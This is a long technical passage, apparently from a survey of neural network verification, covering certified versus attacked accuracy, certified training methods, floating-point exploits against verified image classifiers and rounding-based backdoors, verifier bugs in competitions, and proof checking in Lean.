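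This sampling-based guarantee applies to random inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose an attack succeeds only if each of 784 pixels moves at least halfway to its limit in a particular direction. A point drawn uniformly from the box of allowed changes does this with probability 4⁻⁷⁸⁴, so no feasible number of samples would reveal the attack. Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, and its guarantee covers every change within the certified radius, but only for the smoothed classifier.

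Among methods that don't rely on sampling, building the guarantee into the architecture works for the largest networks. The 1-Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues have up to two billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG-16. This approach doesn't help verify a network already trained in the ordinary way.

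## The gap between proved and measured robustness

Verifiers and attacks bound the same unknown number from opposite sides. A network's true robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that it labels correctly throughout the perturbation set. For large networks nobody can compute it, but

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Verified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy if the verifier is sound, and accuracy under attack is at least the true robust accuracy because every successful attack is a real error. The gap between the two measured figures is the share of images that the verifier couldn't prove robust and the attack couldn't break. For the images in this gap that are robust, the verifier was too loose or ran out of time, and for the rest the attack was too weak.

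When a network is trained on adversarial examples, a verifier may be able to prove almost none of its measured robustness. For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that compares training methods under equal conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It classified 88.7 per cent of clean test images correctly and 72.4 per cent under attack. A complete verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a verifier on a similar network and proved it robust on 1.2 per cent of 500 images.

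Certified training makes the gap much smaller. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used it on a network of the same design, which reached a certified accuracy of 65.1 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 68.4 per cent. This certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the adversarially trained network's 72.4 per cent accuracy under attack. Certified training accounts for 4.0 of these points because it lowers accuracy under attack, and undecided images account for the other 3.3. At ε = 8/255 the shortfall is 6.2 points, of which 5.3 come from training and 0.9 from undecided images.

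Neither figure includes the loss of ordinary accuracy, which was 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 at 8/255. A small gap alone is therefore not an achievement. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network that gives every image the same label has no gap, because its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack are both 10 per cent.

### Why ordinary networks resist proof

Standard training adjusts the weights to fit individual images. Adversarial training first runs an attack on each image and then adjusts the weights to fit the altered image. Both methods evaluate the network only at single points, so neither optimizes for tight bounds over a whole set of inputs.

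One result is that many neurons are unstable. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in CTBench's digit classifiers by running 50 noisy copies of each image through the networks and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Adversarial training reduced the share compared with standard training. At ε = 0.1, training on interval bounds reduced it to about a third of the share under adversarial training.

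Cancellation between neurons also makes robustness harder to prove. Near the input (1, 0), both neurons of the small network from earlier sections are active and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. If each input moves by up to ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε, but interval arithmetic gives 4ε because it misses that x₂ cancels. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the ratio of the exact width to the interval width the tightness, which here is ½. They proved that tightness at the start of training falls exponentially with depth in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. In their experiments on ReLU networks, training with interval bounds greatly raised tightness, while other methods barely changed it.

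Requiring tight interval bounds restricts what a network can compute. For a two-layer linear network, the bounds are exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the product of its two weight matrices has d² entries, but a designer can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of them. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. This restriction helps explain why networks that are easy to prove robust are less accurate.

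### Training on a bound

The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy

L(m) = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the score of the correct class minus that of rival i. For robustness one would like to minimise the largest loss over the perturbation set, L_worst, but computing it is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss L_adv at the input that an attack finds. Interval training replaces each mᵢ by the lower bound lᵢ that interval arithmetic gives over the whole set:

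L_IBP = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−lᵢ)).

The loss falls as any margin rises, so L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP. In the running example, the smallest margin over the box is 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.47. The interval bound of −1.5 gives a loss of 1.70.

At the start of training the interval bounds are so loose that the weights often diverge. The training program therefore raises ε gradually from zero and mixes in the ordinary loss:

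κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_IBP.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, added a tighter bound to this loss. Their CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and runs CROWN's backward substitution only once, from the output. It then trains on the margin bound

l = (1 − β)·l_IBP + β·l_CROWN.

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss still lies above L_worst. The program can move β from 1 to 0 during training, which gives tight bounds early and pure interval bounds at the end.

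In the original experiments, CROWN-IBP reached 54 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 44 per cent for training with pure intervals. Most of that lead disappeared when Mao and colleagues tuned both methods equally for CTBench. CROWN-IBP then scored 57.1 per cent against 56.0 at 2/255, and it scored lower than pure intervals at 8/255.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

Later methods weaken the interval loss, because its upper bound is so high that minimising it costs too much accuracy. SABR, from 2023, attacks the image and draws a small box around the altered image, with half-width λε and wholly inside the perturbation set. It then applies interval arithmetic to this box only:

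L_SABR = L_IBP computed over { x″ : |x″ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ λε for every i },

where c is the altered image, moved inwards if necessary. With λ = 1 this is interval training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. In the running example with λ = 0.1, suppose the attack finds (1, 0). The centre moves to (0.9, 0), interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.3 over the small box, and the loss is 0.55, much closer to the true 0.47 than 1.70 is.

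MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP.

In the example, if the attack finds the smallest margin and α is 0.1, this gives a loss of 0.60. CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the margins instead of the losses and then computes the loss once. The averaged margin is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the loss is 0.55. TAPS splits the network, using intervals for the early layers and an attack on the later ones, so that their errors partly offset each other.

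None of these losses is a reliable upper bound on L_worst, since the loss can fall below L_worst if the attack misses the worst input. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the full perturbation set.

Melis and colleagues tried very small weights on the interval loss on TinyImageNet, varying the weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α decreased, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply as the networks became too hard to verify.

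### Learning from a robust teacher

The two newest methods in this family also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The teacher is more accurate than the network being trained, called the student, but can't be certified. De Palma's CC-Dist adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty that grows with the distance between the student's representation and the teacher's. For this penalty, the student's representation is a mixture of its activations under attack and their interval bounds.

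Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT compares the outputs instead. With P for the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes, its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP,

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The student thus learns to give an attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. This sets a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.7 to one class and 0.1 to another, the best margin between them is ln 7, or 1.95, whereas the ordinary adversarial loss always rewards a larger margin. The attack matters: in a test without the interval term, a student that copied the teacher only on clean images had an accuracy under attack of 31 per cent, compared with the teacher's 72.

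### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds usually train worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with each of five relaxations at ε = 0.3, then used the same relaxation to prove its robustness. They measured tightness on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. hBox tracks dependencies between neurons but encloses each unstable ReLU in an interval.

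| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP bound only | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

Jovanović and colleagues also proved that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best certified accuracy it can reach over all choices of weights is at least as high. The theorem assumes an optimiser that finds the best weights. Real training follows gradients and may not find them, so they looked at the shape of the loss to explain why tighter relaxations can do worse in practice. The last two columns show the properties they identified.

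A bound is discontinuous if it can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w, has a smallest output of 1 for any w between −1 and 1. Interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most 0, because it uses slope 0 for the line that bounds the ReLU from below. When w rises just above 0, CROWN switches to slope 1 and the bound falls to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the bound on the other side.

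Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. Zonotope and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the polynomials can have degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

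To isolate the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the bounds change but never exceeds the constant. With a constant of 1, the continuous version certified 80 per cent. The version with the most jumps certified only 57 per cent on average, even though its bounds were tighter. With a constant of 0.01, the jumps did no harm. The researchers then tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and no variant beat plain intervals.

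Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smoothing removes jumps and flattens minor local optima. The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer digit classifier at ε = 0.1. A complete verifier checked every network.

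| Bounds used in training | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 90.0% | 91.5% |

Smoothing reversed the order, as the explanation predicts. The smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network, so the two columns are not fully comparable, but comparisons within each column are fair. A form of smoothing that needs less computation, which averages the gradients at two random points, also worked on a wide five-layer network for CIFAR-10. With CROWN's bounds, it reached 59.3 per cent at 2/255, against 56.4 for MTL-IBP. CROWN's bounds still take too much computation for the seven-layer networks used in most comparisons. At 8/255, interval training remained ahead on the small network.

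Training also changes which bounds are tight, so a bound that is tight on an ordinary network may be loose on one trained for verification. Zhang and colleagues took a digit classifier trained with interval bounds and tried to verify its robustness at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds failed to prove robustness for 10.7 per cent of images, while CROWN failed for 65.3 per cent. CROWN did worse because its linear lower bound on a ReLU can be negative, although the ReLU's output cannot, and because training had adapted the network's weights to interval bounds.

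### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ boxes. All figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images, except that De Palma certified the adversarially trained networks on only the first 500. The competition networks are the standard-width classifiers that Kaulen measured for the 2026 verification competition.

| Method and source | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
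|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 88.2 | 1.2 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Intervals (CTBench) | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| CROWN-IBP (CTBench) | 67.6 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 48.3 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| SABR (CTBench) | 77.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| MTL-IBP (CTBench) | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs (De Palma) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 55.2 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
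| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| Competition networks (Kaulen) | 83.5 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| SortNet (quoted by Melis and colleagues) | 67.7 | 56.9 | – | 54.8 | 40.4 | – |

The attacks differ slightly. De Palma and Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. To test the certified networks, Mao and colleagues combined a gradient attack with the verifier's search for counterexamples. For the competition networks, the column gives the share of images that are correctly classified and have no known counterexample.

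At 2/255, the competition network has the highest certified accuracy and the highest clean accuracy of the provable networks. At 8/255, all the ReLU networks except CROWN-IBP's are within one point of each other in certified accuracy. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network without ReLUs, is almost five points ahead of them, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental weakness at this radius.

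Small differences in the table mean little. Melis and colleagues report 35.8 per cent for AD-CERT at 8/255 in one comparison and 35.6 per cent in another with the same hyperparameters. When they trained CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, it reached 59.8 per cent, compared with the 64.4 per cent that De Palma obtained. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow this difference.

Unequal tuning has also exaggerated progress. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.1 per cent for interval training and 93.6 per cent for the best later methods. When Mao and colleagues tuned the methods equally and corrected the code, they got 93.8 per cent for interval training and 93.95 per cent for the best method.

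Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by one network each, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They use an optimiser to search for the whole curve of best trade-offs, with an incomplete verifier that needs little compute. Several older methods performed better than their published results, and recent advances were smaller than claimed, especially at large radii. SABR was generally best when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP was generally best when certified accuracy matters most.

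Adversarial training can achieve more than the attacked column shows, because the networks in the table are small. In Yang and colleagues' study of equilibrium models, a larger ordinary network kept 52.2 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255. The best proved figure in the table is about 12 points below that measured one.

A common CIFAR-10 test for ℓ2 changes uses a radius of 0.5, where smoothing and Lipschitz methods work best. Gao and colleagues certified 45 per cent at this radius with a smoothed equilibrium model, but this result does not belong in the same ranking because it uses a different perturbation set and its guarantee is probabilistic.

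### Small networks with almost no gap

On small networks, complete verification can prove nearly every image robust or find an attack that changes its classification. Balauca and colleagues used interval bounds to train a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack were both 45.36 per cent. For a very small digit classifier trained with α-CROWN's bounds, certified accuracy was 85.15 per cent and accuracy under attack was 85.17 per cent.

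In such cases the attack must have found almost every counterexample. This suggests that most undecided images in larger certified networks are robust, and that the verifier falls short more often than the attack does. Attacks may do worse on other kinds of network. They found none of the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, for example.

With the same training method, the gap grows as networks get larger. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it was 1.4 points with 281,000 parameters, 2.7 with 1.25 million and 3.3 with 17 million. The larger networks are still better, because their certified accuracy rose from 53.8 to 56.4 and then to 64.4 per cent. A large network can also have a small gap. The seven-layer interval-trained network has 17 million parameters too, but only 0.11 per cent of its images are undecided. Its low accuracy under attack shows that training had already reduced its accuracy to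 make it easier to verify.

### What theory allows

One theorem suggests that these losses don't reflect a limit on provable networks in general. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates f so well that interval arithmetic on the network gives the range of f over every box of inputs to within δ at each end.

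The running example shows how this is possible. Interval arithmetic gave h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4, although the true maximum is 2. Replace the sum by

2 − ReLU(2 − h₁ − h₂).

Inside the input box this equals h₁ + h₂, so the network's outputs there stay the same, but interval arithmetic now gives a maximum of 2 and proves a margin of at least 0.5. However, choosing the constant requires knowing the true maximum.

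Baader and colleagues use a similar cap throughout their construction. They cut f into thin horizontal slices and approximate each slice by a network whose output stays within a short interval, so each slice can add only a small error. Each of these networks is a sum of bumps placed on a grid of inputs. The theorem proves that accurate, interval-provable networks exist, but not that one of practical size does. It sets no limit on the number of bumps, and even two grid cells per coordinate would give 2³⁰⁷² cells for a CIFAR-10 image. It also gives no method for finding the network by training.

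The negative results concern exact bounds, so they do not contradict Baader and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only bounds within δ. For example, Mao, Zhang and Vechev's theorem about networks that compute the larger of two numbers rules out exact triangle relaxations, and therefore exact intervals too. The restriction on signs described above likewise applies only if intervals must be exact on every box.

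The data can limit robustness regardless of the network or verifier. If two test inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other in the ℓ∞ norm, their perturbation sets share a point. No classifier can give that point both labels, so at most one of the two inputs can be proved robust. Suppose two equally common classes are uniformly distributed, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 classifies every point correctly, but with ε = 0.1 no classifier can be robust on more than 90 per cent of the inputs. If the same input can belong to either class, even ordinary accuracy stays below 100 per cent.

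Calculating this limit for photographs would require knowing the distribution of all images and their labels. The six certified digit classifiers that Mao and colleagues compared in CTBench fail on many of the same images. At ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six, whereas independent failures would have produced almost no such cases. Some of these digits may be ambiguous, but the six training methods are closely related and may share a weakness. For CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 hardly affects how people label a picture, so overlap between classes probably explains little of the gap between 40 and 100 per cent.

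## Whether a proof holds for the deployed system

A verdict of "proved" may not hold for the deployed program, although certified accuracy counts it as if it did. Computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact, verifiers have bugs, the file that a verifier reads can differ from the program that runs, and the proved property may not be the one that users need.

### Rounding and the order of addition

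Most proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. A computer stores weights and activations as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits.

When the margin is small, rounding a single constant can invalidate a robustness proof. In the small network from earlier sections, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. If the correct class had a score of 2.0000001 instead of 2.5, the margin would be at least 0.0000001 everywhere, and the network would be robust. But the nearest single-precision number to 2.0000001 is 2, so the computed margin at the input (1, 1) would be exactly 0, and the two classes would tie.

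The order of additions matters too. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, single precision can represent only even numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit double precision, both sums are 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software and the number of inputs processed together. When many additions run in parallel, the order can change between runs.

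Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute robustness proofs for ordinary trained image classifiers. The proofs came from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust around it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the ℓ∞ box with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
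3. Change small patches of this point at random, by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin in the real program.

Researchers tried five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. For each one, they found images that the network misclassified even though the verifier MIPVerify had certified that no such images existed.

This attack needs an image whose smallest margin is about the size of the rounding error. A verifier could therefore require a larger margin, but this is only safe if someone has proved how large the rounding error can get. The rounding error can be very large in a network that an attacker has built.

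### Networks built to exploit rounding

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, despite rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

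A verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the deployed program's output can still fall outside those bounds if the program adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so both bounds are 2. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones rounds each of them away, and returns 0 after subtracting 2²⁴. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, since the exact answer is also 2.

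If the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations as the program, its intervals contain the computed output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers does not always produce these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

They turned these sums into backdoors. A neuron with a constant input computes a sum that depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and the result switches on a hidden part of the network that changes the predicted label. They built such backdoors into a digit classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent when a backdoor was active. They tested the order backdoors in eight settings, combining two software libraries, two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

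| What activates the backdoor | Where it became active | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | At the chosen precision | 8 of 8 |
| Order, in a sum that is easy to bound | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 8 |
| Order, in a harder sum | 1 of 8 settings | 4 of 8 |
| Order, in the hardest sum | 0 of 8 settings | 8 of 8 |

With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the easy backdoor was active when the network received images one at a time but not in batches of ten. Four verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, missed the harder backdoor. The other four may have detected it only because their bounds were looser.

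These attacks require control over the network's weights, so they matter most to someone who accepts a stranger's network because it passed a verifier. The precision backdoor is the most worrying because it worked in a real setting and no verifier detected it. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that one would have to assume the program is deterministic and model it in detail. Another option is to use integer or fixed-point arithmetic, which either removes the problem or puts a known limit on rounding errors.

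### False proofs from faulty verifiers

A sound method can still give false proofs if its code has a bug. SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples, tests for such bugs. Zhou and colleagues hid the planted points by training each network to misclassify them by only a small difference in scores, while also training it against attacks from the previous 300 passes through the data. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. The original benchmark also includes questions without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume the answer is always "not robust". In the version for the 2025 competition, every question had a counterexample.

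Four of the networks use average pooling, which replaces each small window of activations with its mean. Two of these four have ten planted counterexamples in total, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported proofs of robustness for all ten when they split on neurons. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. It computed them as if the pooling window always moved by exactly its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug.

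The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs in 29 of 30 cases on two vision transformers and a tanh network. Its developers suspect that the problem lies in its connection to the optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had returned a proof for every question about vision transformers, and the error was discovered only later.

The auto_LiRPA bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. The competition mostly relies on disagreement between tools to expose errors, so it can miss a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. One of its benchmarks avoids this problem by encoding 100 logical formulas as networks, half with a solution and half without, so the right answers are known in advance.

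### Verdicts that depend on a millionth

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows how many verdicts they counted as wrong or lacking a counterexample.

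| Tool | No tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The whole increase comes from "proved" verdicts that newly accepted counterexamples contradicted. SobolBox bases these verdicts on samples, and its developer describes them as unsound. For the other tools, the increase does not show that the proofs were false. In the small network with a score of 2.0000001, the margin is always positive, so a proof of robustness is correct. But with the tolerance, the input (1, 1) would count as a counterexample, and the correct proof would count as an error.

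The 2026 rules remove this contradiction. Ladner and colleagues run each counterexample in one fixed software environment and require its input to lie exactly in the perturbation set. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds, so a very close verdict may not hold in a different environment.

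Under these rules, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported results, nnenum had 58, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. NeuralSAT's 94 were about 3 per cent of its answers, which is a lot for a tool meant to provide certainty. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. PyRAT and the AI-written Vibecheck had none, which is encouraging only for questions where some tool found a valid counterexample.

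### When the verified file is not the running program

Developers usually write and train a network in PyTorch, export it to the exchange format ONNX, and give the file to a verifier. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verified computation can differ from the original network's. One common export method runs the program once and records the operations. If the program chooses between two branches depending on its input, the file contains only the branch taken in that run. Conventions for padding an image, ordering its colours or preparing its pixel values can also differ.

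Implementation errors often cause no crash. Suppose a network computes scores for ten images and ten classes, then adds one constant per class. If the program adds the constants per image instead, the table of scores has the same shape and the program still runs, but it computes a different function, so a proof about the correct function does not apply to it.

Sometimes a benchmark's developers deliberately replace the original network, and the proofs then cover only the replacement. One competition benchmark concerns networks that help a database find its records. The original system uses a tree of small networks, in which the first decides which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle this choice, so the developers trained one larger network to replace the tree. Similarly, the benchmark for YOLO, a system that finds objects in images, replaces most of the original network with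 a much smaller one.

The property is also stored in a file, which different tools can read differently. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read it, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what these programs accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made programs for reading it.

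### Proofs that a second program can check

One remedy for faulty verifiers is to make them write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, such a certificate can list the final cases and, for each one, the multipliers that combine known inequalities into the required bound. In the running example, the following certificate proves that h₁ + h₂ is at most 2:

| Case | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ | Inequalities to add |
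|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | ½ times x₁ ≤ 1, and ½ times −x₂ ≤ 1 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1, and x₂ ≤ 1 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each upper bound is valid, and that the additions give 2 every time. It can use exact fractions, and the check does not depend on how the verifier found the splits or multipliers. A bug in the search can therefore make the verifier fail, but it cannot produce a false proof that passes the check.

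Checking a certificate still requires trusting the checker's code and the translation of the network and property into inequalities. A certificate about real numbers also does not cover rounding in the deployed program. Size is another obstacle, because a certificate would need an entry for every case the verifier closed, and one quadrotor proof described earlier had 1.1 billion subproblems.

Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only with particular verifiers, so it cannot be used to test others. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers, also presents a method for producing and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

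### Certifiers inside a proof assistant

Researchers can also prove once that a certifier's method is correct for every network, instead of checking each result. They do this in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof with a small core called the kernel. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) imports trained networks into another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and proves properties about them.

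TorchLean, the system that George and colleagues built in Lean, also addresses the export problem. A developer defines the network once, and TorchLean uses the same graph of operations to run, train and verify it. The dimensions of every array are part of its type, so Lean rejects many mismatched operations before the program runs. The graph can use real numbers, intervals, or an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, including rounding.

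George and colleagues proved in Lean that the interval rule for each operation is sound, so applying the rules in sequence gives a sound final interval. For tighter bounds, a fast program outside Lean can supply the slopes and bounds of α-CROWN, and a checker in Lean recomputes each step.

Of 30 claims about digit classifiers, interval bounds in TorchLean proved none and CROWN proved six. α-CROWN, running outside Lean, produced 13 proofs, but these do not count as checked until Lean has replayed them. Even the six are not fully checked, because the replay saves time by using the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot verify. The exact model of single precision avoids this problem but is extremely slow. One small stage of training a controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

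A user of TorchLean therefore still has to trust Lean's kernel, the definitions of the operations, and, for these results, the computer's arithmetic. The proof also doesn't cover code for graphics processors. George and colleagues specify what each of these routines should compute, but they generally test or assume that it does so. They list these assumptions, so readers can more easily see what a given proof leaves out.

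### Proofs of the wrong property

None of these remedies helps if the verified property omits changes that the system should tolerate. For example, shifting a one-pixel-wide white line sideways by one pixel on a black background changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so the new image lies outside every ℓ∞ box around the original with ε below 1. A proof at ε = 0.1 does not cover this shift, although people would hardly notice it. Such a proof also does not cover many rotations or a sticker over part of a sign. For text, rewording a sentence can move its embedding outside a small verified ball.

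Some benchmarks start from the physical change instead. In MetaRoom, as the camera moves slightly, the image follows a curved path through the space of possible images. The developers record each pixel's lowest and highest values along the path, and the verifier checks the box defined by these ranges. A proof for the box covers every view on the path, but the box also contains images that no camera could take, and a counterexample may be one of them. The slanted-digit benchmark described earlier depends instead on how accurately its generative model draws digits. NNV can also verify networks whose weights may change slightly, and NeuralSAT's developers published *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* in 2026.

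The condition on the output can be too weak as well. In the YOLO benchmark, robustness means that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network could meet this condition while reporting objects that are not there.

A perturbation set can also be too large, if it contains inputs whose true label differs from the original's. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, studied how often this makes a counterexample misleading. They call a counterexample a false positive if its new label is defensible. In one case, α,β-CROWN changed a 0 until the network labelled it a 6, and the altered digit did look like a 6. To judge thousands of images, the researchers used 9 other classifiers for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30 per cent of them chose.

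They report false-positive rates of 6.9 per cent for digits and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10, but according to their tables, each figure is for a single network. Across all the networks and values of ε they tested, the rates are 5.7 and 3.4 per cent.

Afzal and colleagues also inspected the counterexamples for one network per dataset by eye. For the digit network, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors had defensible labels. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4 per cent, slightly below the 12.86 per cent they state. The rate for CIFAR-10 was 5.7 per cent. The other classifiers had therefore missed more than half of the false positives on digits and most of those on CIFAR-10.

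Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to let the network give an altered image any label that the other classifiers accept for the original. The number of proofs for digits rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The relaxed property is only as reliable as the other classifiers, because it permits a wrong label if several of them choose it.

The study covers only counterexamples, but the same problem can make a proof misleading. In the earlier example, one class covers inputs from 0 to 1 and the other covers inputs from 1 to 2. If a network labels 0.95 correctly, a correct proof that it is robust there with ε = 0.1 guarantees that it mislabels every input between 1 and 1.05.

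### Standards and aviation

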